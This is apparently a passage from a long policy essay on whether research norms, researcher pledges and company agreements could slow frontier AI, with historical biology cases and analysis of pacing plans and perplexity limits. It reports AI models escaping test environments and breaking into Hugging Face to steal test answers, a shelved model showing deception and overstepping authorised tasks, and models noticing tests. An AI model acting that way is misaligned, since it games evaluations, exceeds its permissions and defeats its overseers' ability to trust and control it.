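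*The Asilomar Conference* (Grace, 2015), a case study for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, collects the reasons that participants and historians give for this success. The field was small, few companies were involved yet, and the main funder supported the guidelines. Many scientists also feared that outsiders would regulate them if they did not regulate themselves. On the last night, a law professor explained what might happen to them if their research hurt someone, and by several accounts the talk frightened them into agreeing on recommendations the next day. The prospect of a law therefore helped establish the norm, although no law was needed.

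Grace also describes a bias that any such norm has to overcome. Several of the scientists noticed that people thought their own experiments were safe but agreed that other people's might not be. Pollack admitted that he would probably have explained away his worries if they had affected his own work.

*Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025) gives a less flattering history. Two signers of the 1974 letter, Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, had developed the basic cloning technique. Stanford applied for a patent on it that November, during the moratorium, and Boyer co-founded Genentech in 1976. Several teams were soon racing to clone the insulin gene. In early 1977, researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, used a piece of carrier DNA that the NIH had not yet certified. After discovering the breach, they kept working with the resulting material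 for weeks before eventually destroying it. An observer in Boyer's laboratory reported that among the young scientists "it seemed almost chic not to know the NIH rules".

Genentech found a legal way around the guidelines. They dealt with natural genes, which might carry unknown hazards, so the company built an artificial insulin gene from chemicals. This was arguably safer, and it shows how a rule can steer research towards a different method. The switch was easier because it led to the same product, whereas a company that gave up agents would have to give up its product too.

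The moratorium lasted only seven months and did not affect most of biology. The feared dangers proved almost nonexistent, so nobody learned whether scientists would have accepted a long halt. In *Asilomar and recombinant DNA*, Berg (2004) doubted that the same approach would succeed with later controversies, partly because economic self-interest often complicates them.

### Other attempts in biology

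The table compares the moratorium with four other cases. The numbers of groups are rough judgements, since nobody keeps a register.

| Case | Groups able to do it | Cost of entry | Ease of detection | Benefit forgone | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA moratorium, 1974–75 | Dozens of laboratories | Moderate, falling fast | Fairly easy in a small field that published its results | Seven months of some promising research | Everyone complied until guidelines replaced it |
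| Norm against editing human embryos for pregnancy, broken in 2018 | Hundreds of laboratories and clinics | Low | Hard before a birth | Small, since other ways to avoid most inherited diseases exist | One scientist broke it and went to prison; start-ups later revived the idea |
| US pause on gain-of-function funding, 2014–17 | A few dozen secure laboratories | High | Easy for work with federal money | Disputed knowledge about pandemics | Funding stopped, with exemptions, then resumed under review |
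| Call against mirror life, 2024 onward | None yet | Very high | Fairly easy so far | Small so far | Leading researchers gave up the goal |
| Soviet weapons programme after the 1972 treaty | A few states | High for a large programme | Very hard without inspections | A military advantage, as Soviet leaders saw it | A large secret programme for about two decades |

Human embryo editing is an example of research that was easy to do. The Chinese researcher Junjiu Huang reported the first edited human embryos in 2015, using embryos that could not have become babies. MIT Technology Review's *Years before CRISPR babies, this man was the first* (2018) remarks, "It was so easy", and adds that anyone could have done it. Leading Western journals rejected Huang's paper, but a less prominent one published it.

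The biophysicist He Jiankui then went much further. *The untold story of the 'circle of trust'* (Cohen, 2019) describes him meeting couples in Shenzhen in June 2017 to discuss taking part in his experiment. The experiment became public in November 2018, after twin girls were born. Several foreign scientists had known of his plans, and some had objected privately, but none had raised a public alarm. The Progress Educational Trust reports that *Nature* and *JAMA* rejected his manuscript, largely on ethical grounds, but this was after the births. He served three years in prison, a punishment imposed by the Chinese state rather than his profession.

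The norm is now under commercial pressure. Undark (2026) names three start-ups that had considered editing embryos for pregnancies. Two have since closed, citing money problems and internal conflict, according to the Center for Genetics and Society. The stigma may have made it harder to raise money, but neither company said so, and a co-founder of one has started another company. Smith and Hunt (2026) argue in *Society is not ready to bet on embryo editing* for at least ten more years without it, because the medical need is small and nobody has shown that it is safe.

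Gain-of-function research makes viruses more contagious or more deadly in order to study them. In January 2012, 39 influenza researchers agreed to stop some of this work for 60 days, and they ended up waiting a year. The US government later paused its funding for such research on influenza, SARS and MERS. Like the 2001 limits on stem cell research, this pause bound only people who wanted federal money. It stopped 21 projects, though the NIH then exempted ten. In 2017 the government resumed funding, with a review of each proposal.

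Mirror bacteria would be made from mirror images of the molecules in all known organisms, and immune systems might fail to recognise them. In December 2024, 38 scientists, including some who had been working towards mirror cells, warned in *Science* that nobody should build them. *Spineless again*, in the campaign newsletter Biosafety Now, complains that about 300 participants at a 2025 meeting to mark Asilomar's fiftieth anniversary agreed on this threat but not on gain-of-function research. It argues that this gets the priorities backwards, since dangerous new viruses already exist and mirror bacteria do not. But agreement was probably easier on mirror bacteria because they do not exist, so hardly anyone's career depends on them, while many careers depend on virology.

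The Soviet biological weapons programme is the worst case. The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, bans developing such weapons as well as using them. *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences* (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025) calls it a remarkable achievement, with no documented case in 50 years of one state attacking another with a biological agent, but notes that it has no provisions for verification. The Soviet Union helped sponsor the treaty and then greatly expanded its weapons research, which came to employ tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and officials blamed bad meat. Outsiders learned the extent of the programme only after a senior scientist defected in 1989.

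Ken Alibek, once one of the programme's leaders, later said he had believed that the United States was secretly doing the same. Scientists in a closed institute cannot easily check such a claim. Colleagues abroad don't know what the institute does, so they cannot shame the scientists who work there.

### Which conditions AI shares

Norms against certain research seem to have held best where few people could do the work, outsiders could see it, and nobody gave up much by refraining. Whether such a norm would hold in AI depends on what it forbids.

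Only a handful of companies can now afford to train a frontier model, so a norm against superintelligence would need the agreement of fewer groups than the 1974 letter did. Superintelligence, like mirror life, does not yet exist. But unlike mirror life, it has investors who have already paid for progress towards it, and the companies would forgo an enormous benefit if they did not build it.

Detection is harder than the size of the data centres suggests. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the answers to a test. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that one of them was an internal research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. Hugging Face noticed the intrusion days before OpenAI traced it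 to its own tests. Without the break-in, few people outside OpenAI would have had reason to ask what the prototype could do.

A norm against agents in general would be much harder to maintain. Anyone with access to a capable model can build an agent with a short loop of ordinary code, so the barrier to entry is closer to that for embryo editing. Selling agents is already respectable. AI researchers would also have to agree first on how much autonomy is too much, whereas the scientists of 1974 could name the experiments they wanted to postpone. A narrower norm might work better, such as one against letting an AI design its successor without a person approving each major step.

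### Two public statements

The Future of Life Institute published its *Statement on Superintelligence* on 22 October 2025 (Bloomberg, *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*, 2025). The statement calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports the idea. By July 2026 it had 71,390 signatures, of which 5,000 came from Ekō's copy of the petition.

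The early signers ranged from the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio to the political strategist Steve Bannon and the Duke and Duchess of Sussex. Several combined the call with support for assistive AI. In the announcement, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), the historian Yuval Noah Harari recommends "building controllable AI tools to help real people today". So the statement asks for a cap on capability and, less formally, for steering research toward assistive AI. It is weak as a professional norm because most of the signers could not build a superintelligence, whereas Berg's letter carried weight because the scientists who wrote it were giving up their own experiments.

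By the latest count, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies have signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement first published on 28 July. The signers include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. They warn that automated AI research might speed up progress beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the results. Their only request is that the US government support international work on the technology and rules needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

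The letter calls for the means to slow down later. It doesn't call for any company to slow down now, and it doesn't mention assistive AI. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many of the signers, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause". No signer promised to refuse any work. US congressman Gottheimer (2026) endorsed the letter a week later in *Gottheimer Supports "Pacing the Frontier" Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation* and used it to argue for mandatory rules, which goes beyond what it requests.

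The statement may still matter because of what the signers learned about one another. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wrote that he had signed because it "helps establish common knowledge" that companies may need to coordinate. In an assurance game, each side holds back only if it is confident enough that the other will too. A public list of names is some evidence of that, though weak, because signing demanded very little of the signers. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote beside his signature that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally".

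Even this mild request made some people cautious. An online copy of the list by akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, shows 1,134 signers on the first day, of whom 267 were anonymous. Some may have wanted privacy. But nearly a quarter of the signers withheld their names from a statement that senior executives had also signed, so fewer people would probably sign one that their employers opposed.

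According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), OpenAI paused its own model training that summer, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the Hugging Face breach had forced it to. The company was reacting to an accident, which suggests that a visible failure may influence a company more than a petition does.

### Recruits who name a safety practice

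*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) gives a more optimistic account of how norms spread. When Anthropic adopts a responsible practice and a candidate with several offers joins because of it, Amodei asks the candidate to explain this to the companies they turned down. After a few candidates have done so, he writes, those companies "almost without fail" become much more interested in the practice. He calls this a "Race to the Top" and says customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect.

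The mechanism is plausible because AI talent is scarce and expensive. Suppose a practice costs $20 million a year and attracts ten researchers, each worth $3 million a year more to the company than they cost. A rival that copies the practice and gets the same benefit gains a net $10 million a year.

Amodei offers no data for this claim, and he has an interest in it because it justifies running a company at the front of a race he considers dangerous. Some outside evidence fits the first step of his argument. The investment firm SignalFire found in 2025 that engineers were about eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to move the other way. SignalFire did not establish why, and Anthropic's rapid growth and rising share value could explain much of the difference.

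Some evidence also points to copying. Anthropic published a policy in September 2023 that tied stronger safeguards to more dangerous capabilities. OpenAI published a comparable framework that December, and Google DeepMind published one in May 2024. But governments were also pressing for such policies. Britain asked the leading companies for their safety policies before its AI summit in November 2023, and 16 companies promised at a summit in Seoul the following May to publish such frameworks. The order of events fits Amodei's account and government pressure equally well. A better test would compare practices that recruits mentioned with similar ones they did not, but only the companies have those records.

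Companies can also follow their rivals in loosening safeguards. In April 2025 OpenAI said that it might relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

Even if Amodei is right, the practices that have spread are ones a company can adopt while still selling agents. Giving up agents could cost a frontier company billions of dollars a year, far more than it could plausibly gain from better recruiting. Researchers also can't reward a frontier company for choosing assistive AI, because none has done so. Smaller employers such as LawZero and Thinking Machines come closer to that choice, and researchers' decisions about where to work may have the most effect there. If enough good researchers joined them and explained why, larger companies might at least set up similar teams to compete for the same people.

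### What researchers say they want

A professional norm depends on people believing in it, and there is little evidence on whether AI researchers prefer assistive AI. The Foresight Institute interviewed experts for its scenario about tool AI and reported that nearly all of them preferred such a future, at least for the near term. The 13 people it names as having given interviews or feedback include one from Anthropic, two from Google and its DeepMind laboratory, and Aguirre, the best-known advocate of tool AI. The institute chose people who could help it describe such a future, so their agreement is weak evidence of what the field as a whole prefers.

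Two informal polls seem to contradict this. About 30 people voted in *Poll on De/Accelerating AI* on LessWrong, where many readers worry about AI risk. They gave their strongest support to a global pause and almost none to a ban on AI agents. In the other poll, on the Effective Altruism Forum, only one of 39 votes went to banning agents.

The second result is less striking than it looks. *Polls on De/Accelerating AI* asked people to place themselves on a scale of 21 positions, from subsidising superintelligence everywhere to much stricter limits. "Ban AI agents" was near the middle. Someone who wanted to pause all AI development would have chosen a stricter position, and so would not have counted as supporting a ban on agents, even though a pause would also stop new agents. The LessWrong poll is better on this point because people could vote on each measure separately. But neither poll was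 limited to AI researchers, and the person who ran them thought voters might have understood the ban as permanent.

The findings are also compatible, since a person can prefer that assistive AI come first and still think a ban on agents unworkable or too broad. None of these exercises covered whether a researcher would turn down a job or a project so that assistive AI comes first.

Concern alone is a poor guide to whether researchers will refuse to do certain work. *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race*, a proposal posted on LessWrong in May 2026, reports that 73 per cent of AI researchers in a 2023 survey were substantially or extremely concerned about AI-enabled bioweapons. It calls for a new survey on the conditions under which researchers would act on such concerns.

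### Whether someone else takes the job

Researchers who consider refusing are often told that someone who cares less will take their place. Suppose that 30 of a team's 100 researchers object to a project and resign. If one in ten of the available replacements would also object, the team ends up with three objectors instead of 30. If hiring takes six months, the company loses 15 researcher-years of work, or about eight weeks of the whole team's time. After that, the team has fewer people who might notice or report a problem.

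Google's experience with Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, supports the objection. In 2018 about 4,000 employees signed a protest letter and around a dozen resigned. Google let the contract lapse and promised not to build AI for weapons. The Pentagon continued the project with other contractors, and in 2025 Google dropped the promise.

The early history of gene cloning is more encouraging. Yi argues that when Berg's laboratory stopped, it left an opening for Boyer and Cohen, who later got the patent. In that sense, others did replace Mertz. But her fellow student John Morrow, who joined Boyer and Cohen to clone the first animal gene, had seen what happened to her project, and he chose a frog gene that was much less likely to raise safety concerns. Mertz's refusal did not stop gene cloning, but it probably influenced how her successors did it. That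 result is useful to people who want to steer AI, but offers little reassurance to those who want nobody to build a superintelligence.

Staff have far more power if they act together. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, and more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave unless he returned. He was back within five days. The threat was credible because the company could not have replaced nearly everyone and Microsoft had offered them all jobs. The employees were also protecting a planned sale of their shares. Employees who refused to build agents, by contrast, would be acting against their financial interests and might have nowhere comparable to go.

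The LessWrong proposal tries to solve part of this problem with a conditional pledge. Researchers would promise to stop advancing AI capabilities for a set number of months, but only if enough colleagues at all the frontier companies promised the same, so nobody would have to go first. Participants could take leave, walk out, or come to work and do only safety research. Until the pledge took effect, a website would show how many people had signed at each company, with the company names hidden.

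The pledge faces considerable obstacles. The writer lists seven companies that would ideally take part, two of them Chinese. If each had an independent 80 per cent chance of reaching the threshold, there would be a 21 per cent chance that all seven did. Leaving some out would make the pledge easier to trigger but less useful, since one commenter estimated that the less trusted American companies were only two to five months behind the leaders. Researchers in China might face worse than dismissal, and many in the United States depend on work visas and would have 60 days to find a new sponsor if they lost their jobs.

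Researchers who refuse may also lose leverage over time, as the writer concedes. A strike works because the employer needs the strikers. At Anthropic, people still direct the agents that do much of the work, so a walkout today would slow the company down. It will matter less who refuses as the agents get better at AI research.

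## Agreements among AI companies

A company that holds back alone may lose customers to its rivals, and companies can replace employees who refuse to do certain work. An agreement among the companies could help with both problems, because each would know that the others were holding back too. In an assurance game, that knowledge is enough to make restraint the better choice. Only a handful of companies can train frontier models, so few people would have to agree. In the autumn of 2026, several of these companies said publicly that they wanted common limits.

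### What an agreement needs

A working agreement needs a measurable limit, a way to check that each company stays within it, and a penalty for breaking it. A promise to be careful with powerful models is too vague to be a limit, since two companies could do very different things and both believe they had kept it. Because the companies compete with one another, they also need some assurance that a court will not treat the agreement as an illegal cartel.

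The check and the cost depend on each other. An agreement deters a company from cheating if

chance of detection × penalty > gain from cheating

Suppose that cheating is worth $2 billion to a company. To deter it, the penalty has to be more than $4 billion if inspectors detect half of all violations, and more than $20 billion if they detect only one in ten. Besides fines, the penalty can also come from rivals, who would probably stop holding back once they found out about the cheating. That threat is weak if they find out too late to catch up.

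Four plans appeared between September and November 2026. Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed a way to slow AI development in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), and his November sequel gave principles for legislation. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, dated 29 September, came between the two. On 30 November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, by its chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman, called for limits on capability.

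| Plan | Limit | Who would check | Cost of breaking it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei's September essay | No level set | Outside evaluators inside each company | Bad publicity |
| White House Accord | Standards that the companies have yet to establish | Similar evaluators | Bad publicity, since the Accord is voluntary |
| Amodei's November principles | A waiting period, and capability thresholds without set levels | Government agencies, licensed testers and embedded evaluators | The government could block a model |
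| Altman and Brockman's statement | Perplexity, with no level set | Nobody named | None named |

### Amodei's three steps

Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down. AI was getting better at helping to build its successors, which had drastically sped up progress since about the summer, and he feared that progress could outrun people's ability to understand and control the results. He was also alarmed by the OpenAI agents that had broken into Hugging Face. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents, with similar goals, could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

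Amodei thinks a slowdown made little sense in 2023 because nobody would have known what to do with the time. Models were then too weak to deceive people or carry out cyberattacks to any significant extent, so researchers could learn little from them about how a dangerous model would behave. Researchers can learn far more from today's models, and he argues that an extra year or two of studying them could greatly reduce the risk that something goes seriously wrong. He wants companies to keep training models but take enough time to make each one safe and let outsiders confirm it.

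The essay proposes three steps. First, each frontier company would give a team of outside evaluators ongoing access much like an employee's. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from their governments where the law made such agreements difficult. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to admitting evaluators immediately, without waiting for anyone else.

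Embedded evaluators would check whether a company keeps its promises, report incidents and examine how it trains its models. This improves on testing models shortly before release, because the most dangerous model may be one the company never releases, like the prototype that helped break into Hugging Face. But evaluators can only compare a company's conduct with its promises, and the September essay set no limit for them to enforce.

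According to Parekh's newsletter post *AI* (2026), Altman, Elon Musk of SpaceX, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft all expressed support within hours, while Jensen Huang of the chip maker NVIDIA dissented. Their replies suggest that each would welcome a slowdown that included its rivals, which is encouraging if the companies are in an assurance game. However, a chief executive can easily endorse a general direction because doing so doesn't require giving up a particular model, as a specific limit would require some company to do.

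### A voluntary accord and a draft law

The White House Accord is also voluntary, so a company that ignored it would break no law. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Altman as saying that AI labs agreed under the Accord to establish standards and best practices for making their systems safer. Amodei writes that it also advocated steps similar to his embedded evaluators. Washington had called Amodei's pacing plan a hoax, according to Parekh, so even this much support was a notable concession. The Accord gives the companies a reason to keep talking, and they could add a limit to it if they ever agree on one.

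By November Amodei was asking for legislation. He wrote that nobody should rely on large technology companies to regulate themselves, because "all it takes is the defection of one company" to endanger the public. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, and Parekh describe what he wants the law to contain:

- Companies would assess the risks each time they started to train a new frontier model or use one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
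- Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test frontier models for dangers such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. The government could block a model's release and also its training or use inside the company.
- Every frontier company would have to admit embedded evaluators.
- A company would have to wait before using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones.
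- Capability thresholds would stop companies from training or deploying stronger models unless safety and security had improved to match.

The waiting period limits the speed of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems with no person involved. Amodei proposes a wait of 60 to 90 days. The wait has less effect than its length suggests, because the company can still use its previous model in the meantime. The table below gives a hypothetical example in which a company replaces its model every 100 days. It shows how much research the company completes in those 100 days, measured by how many days the same work would take without AI.

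| | No wait | 14 days | 75 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model makes research 1.8 times as fast, new one 2 times | 200 | 197 | 185 |
| Old model makes research 2 times as fast, new one 4 times | 400 | 372 | 250 |

A company loses about 8 per cent of its progress to a 75-day wait when the new model is only slightly better, and 38 per cent when it is twice as useful. The rule would therefore have the most effect when self-improvement was fastest, which is when Amodei most wants a way to slow it.

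A limit on improving AI capabilities would be harder to enforce than a limit on the size of a model. A company could train a series of models, each only slightly more capable than the last, unless the law applied to their cumulative improvement. Inspectors would also have to judge what counts as research on capabilities. An agent that fixes an error in training software, for example, may make the next model both safer and more capable.

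### OpenAI's proposal to limit perplexity

Eight days before Altman and Brockman's statement, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested a measure, perplexity, on which companies could base a limit. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argues that most of a model's intelligence comes from learning to predict an enormous amount of text.

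A language model reads text in pieces called tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each point it gives every possible next token a probability. If *p* is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, then

loss = average of −ln *p*

perplexity = *e*<sup>loss</sup>

If a model gives the next three tokens in a sentence probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, its average loss is 1.39 and its perplexity is 4. This means its average uncertainty is the same as in a choice among four equally likely tokens. Lower scores are better, so a model that gave all three tokens a probability of 1/2 would do better, with a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2.

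OpenAI measures its models' loss on some of its own code, which it keeps out of their training. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.76 by the time OpenAI's models began solving open mathematical problems. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, perplexity fell from about 2.7 to 2.1. Pachocki, the chief scientist, expects more "transformative capabilities" at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70, or a perplexity of about 2, but does not know what they will be.

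The LessWrong post *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes the central proposal, that developers commit to limits "based on perplexity and other measurements" and not cross the first until people are better at understanding and monitoring AI. Today's main monitoring method is to read the reasoning a model writes out as it works, and Pachocki gives a successor to this method as an example of such an improvement. He expects current checks on models to become less reliable as models improve, and models to get better at noticing when they are being tested.

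Altman and Brockman adopted perplexity as their "closest approximation of model IQ". They would let the limits loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they did not specify where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that crossed it. So far they have offered a unit of measurement, which is useful because companies need one before they can negotiate a limit.

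An advantage of perplexity over a limit on computing power is that it would reflect any efficiency gains that improved prediction. Companies keep finding ways to get more from the same amount of computing, and a METR employee quoted by Mowshowitz thinks these gains account for much of the recent acceleration.

### Kaplan's reply

Anthropic's chief science officer responded on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) welcomed OpenAI's openness and published Anthropic's own figures, but considered loss alone a poor basis for a limit.

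The companies' scores are not comparable, because each company measures its models on its own code and divides text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict the same passage equally well, each with a total loss of 90. If OpenAI's method divides the passage into 100 tokens and Anthropic's into 150, the average loss per token is 0.9 for OpenAI and 0.6 for Anthropic. A limit of 0.7 would then stop Anthropic but not OpenAI. Davidmanheim raised this problem on the day of the proposal, and OpenAI employees replied that it is easy to correct. They are probably right, since the companies could divide the total loss by the number of characters instead. An outside evaluator could also test every company's model on the same secret text.

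Kaplan's more serious objection is that loss measures only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Developers then use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for outputs that score well, to teach it to write code, solve scientific problems and behave as an assistant. Two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1, have almost the same loss, about 0.904. But The Rupture Brief reports that GPT-4o scores 127 on Anthropic's capability index and o1 scores 142.5. That difference arose after pretraining.

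OpenAI's history supports this objection. Mowshowitz observes that the scores OpenAI published for GPT-4 differ little from those for GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. A limit set just beyond GPT-4 in 2023 would have permitted nearly all of OpenAI's progress until late 2025, including the first capable agents. If an agreement capped only pretraining, companies would probably put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan warns "may be a more dangerous path".

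Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Davidmanheim's post, adds that a developer could game the measure by making a model slightly worse at predicting the test text while barely harming the abilities the developer cares about. Davidmanheim replies that most other measures would be even easier to game. Stein-Perlman also objects that under any cap on finished models, researchers could keep discovering better methods, which could all come into use at once when the cap was lifted or a rival stole them. He would prefer limits on computing or a compulsory delay between building a model and using it.

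### What companies have given up so far

OpenAI and Anthropic have each slowed down in some ways without an agreement. Altman and Brockman report that in September OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models after an agent escaped from an isolated training environment, at what they call "a real competitive cost". OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters reported on 28 September that OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests. *The Wall Street Journal* described more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks. OpenAI released the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

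Anthropic's measures are broader, and Parekh lists them alongside the principles for legislation. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company will not use it for research on making future models more capable, though it may use it for safety and security work. Anthropic has postponed pretraining its next model from November until at least January, and has paused the general release of new frontier models until it has better filters against misuse. Dozens of technical staff have moved to safety and security work, and more than 100 others are following, including some of the most senior people working on capabilities.

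*Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that "a six-week delay is very substantial". He has a point if, as he believes, the American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, because a company with a three-month lead would give up nearly half of it in six weeks. The 14-day wait is far shorter than the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to impose, although he has said that it could grow over time, as *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports. He describes the measures as experiments, so Anthropic can also end them.

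Anthropic's shares rose by about 8 per cent in early trading after the announcement, which suggests that investors did not object. This is weak evidence, because it covers only one morning and investors may have been reacting to other news, but a sharp fall would have discouraged other companies from following Anthropic.

Anthropic has gone furthest in allowing such a check. It let METR's staff work inside the company, and Amodei writes that embedded evaluators have since begun work. But Anthropic withheld most of METR's best evidence from publication. An agreement could work despite such secrecy if evaluators told the other companies only whether Anthropic had stayed within the limit. A yes-or-no answer would also give rivals little reason to speed up.

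### Whether competition law forbids it

The Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade in the United States, and customers who prove such an agreement can recover three times their losses. Good intentions are a poor defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineering association's rule that barred members from bidding against one another on price. The engineers argued that cheap bids would lead to unsafe buildings, but the court held that they could not justify the rule by claiming that competition itself was dangerous.

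Agreements to improve a technology more slowly have also led to antitrust cases. In 1969 the US government accused the large American carmakers of conspiring for years to delay equipment that reduces pollution, and they settled. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing not to compete on cleaning exhaust beyond what the law required. An agreement among AI companies would differ in an important way, because it would hold back technology that might endanger the public rather than technology that protects it. But competitors would still be agreeing to give customers less than they could.

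In September 2026 four chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies had illegally agreed to slow AI development. According to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026), the complaint relies on the companies' public statements, including Amodei's that coordinating on pace would require an antitrust waiver (a government promise not to apply competition law) and Altman's that OpenAI would not wait for one. The subscribers still have to show that the companies agreed, because rivals may lawfully reach the same decision separately.

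That rule protects Anthropic's delay and OpenAI's pause, which each company chose alone. A conditional promise is legally riskier. An article in Lawfare describes a leading AI company's public statement that it would expect to slow down or pause if its closest rivals verifiably did the same. This is the most helpful thing a company can say in an assurance game, but a competition lawyer may hear it as an invitation to form a cartel. The article argues that uncertainty about the law already discourages companies from cooperating on safety, whether or not a court would punish them.

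Others think the companies need no special treatment. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an exemption a ruse. The competition lawyer Evan Miller writes in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that several existing procedures give companies more room for joint safety work than the dispute suggests. When the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business group, asked contributors to *AI & Antitrust* (2026) whether a coordinated slowdown needs special protection, one of the two answers it suggested was that existing law can already recognise genuine safety cooperation.

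Much of the disagreement depends on what the companies want to do together. Courts would rarely object to companies sharing a method for detecting deceptive models, and Altman is probably right that such work need not wait. A joint promise to postpone their next models is much riskier, so Amodei has good reason to want permission first. Legislation would remove the problem, because companies that obey the same law are not conspiring, and competitors may generally lobby for a law together. This is another advantage of Amodei's November plan over his September one.

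### Karpf's and Sacks's objections

Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that competition makes AI more dangerous but does not trust the industry to restrain itself. He thinks Amodei's proposals seem sensible in outline but fail in the details. His best example is the comparison with banking. Government supervisors work inside large banks, and bankers listen to them because the government can impose serious penalties. METR, by contrast, can only report what it sees, and Anthropic decides what becomes public.

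The criticism was fair in September. Amodei largely accepts it in his second essay, where he proposes making evaluators compulsory and letting the government block dangerous models. Anthropic's current evaluators still cannot block a model, and no other company has to admit evaluators until a law passes. Democrats take control of Congress in January and have promised to act on AI, but one of the academics Stanton interviewed expects the president to veto any regulation.

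David Sacks, an investor who has advised President Trump on AI, opposes having any AI regulator. In August, before the first pacing essay, he complained that Amodei wanted "a DMV for AI", referring to the state offices where Americans queue for driving licences. According to Fortune (2026), he argued that models would wait in long queues for approval and that China would not accept the same constraints. The magazine replied that many industries thrive under safety regulation.

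Queues are a real drawback, though Amodei's rules would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, which train few frontier models each year. The argument about China is harder to dismiss. Amodei proposes slowing China too, by blocking its access to advanced chips and foreign data centres and by protecting American models from theft. Whether that would work depends on governments, and no agreement among American companies could settle it.

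### Whether any clause favours assistive AI

All four plans pace or cap AI, and a company could comply with all of them while building only agents. Some clauses might still make assistive systems more attractive. A system that cannot act without a person's permission would probably pass compulsory tests for loss of control more easily. If approval took two months for an assistant and eight for an agent, the assistant could go on sale six months earlier. But Amodei does not propose a faster route for assistants, and a company that could wait might still prefer the agent.

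The speed limit on self-improvement comes closest to restricting autonomy itself, because Amodei fears AI improving itself without people. But whether the wait applies depends on the purpose of the research, not on who directs it. During the wait, a researcher could not ask the new model for advice on a training method, but a team of older agents could work on the same method all night. A rule designed to favour assistive AI would let the new model advise people immediately and delay only its use as an agent.

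A limit on perplexity would restrict how well a model predicts text, an ability that both assistants and agents need, but would leave companies free to use reinforcement learning to make models act for longer on their own. If Kaplan is right about how companies would respond, the limit would steer research toward autonomy.

Amodei has supported measures that would do more for assistive AI, but as economic policy rather than as part of pacing. In June, he suggested tax incentives for retaining workers as one way to deal with job losses, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). An employer that receives $10,000 a year for keeping a bookkeeper has less to gain from replacing the bookkeeper with software, and more reason to buy software that helps the bookkeeper. Such an incentive requires legislation, so AI companies cannot create it by agreement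 among themselves.

In *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, Landymore (2026) quotes Altman as saying that his proposed limits on AI relative to people can rise "as human capabilities grow". Taken literally, this could let a company earn the right to build a more capable model by first making people more capable, which is what Engelbart wanted computers to do. Someone would have to measure human ability as well as perplexity, perhaps by testing people and AI together.

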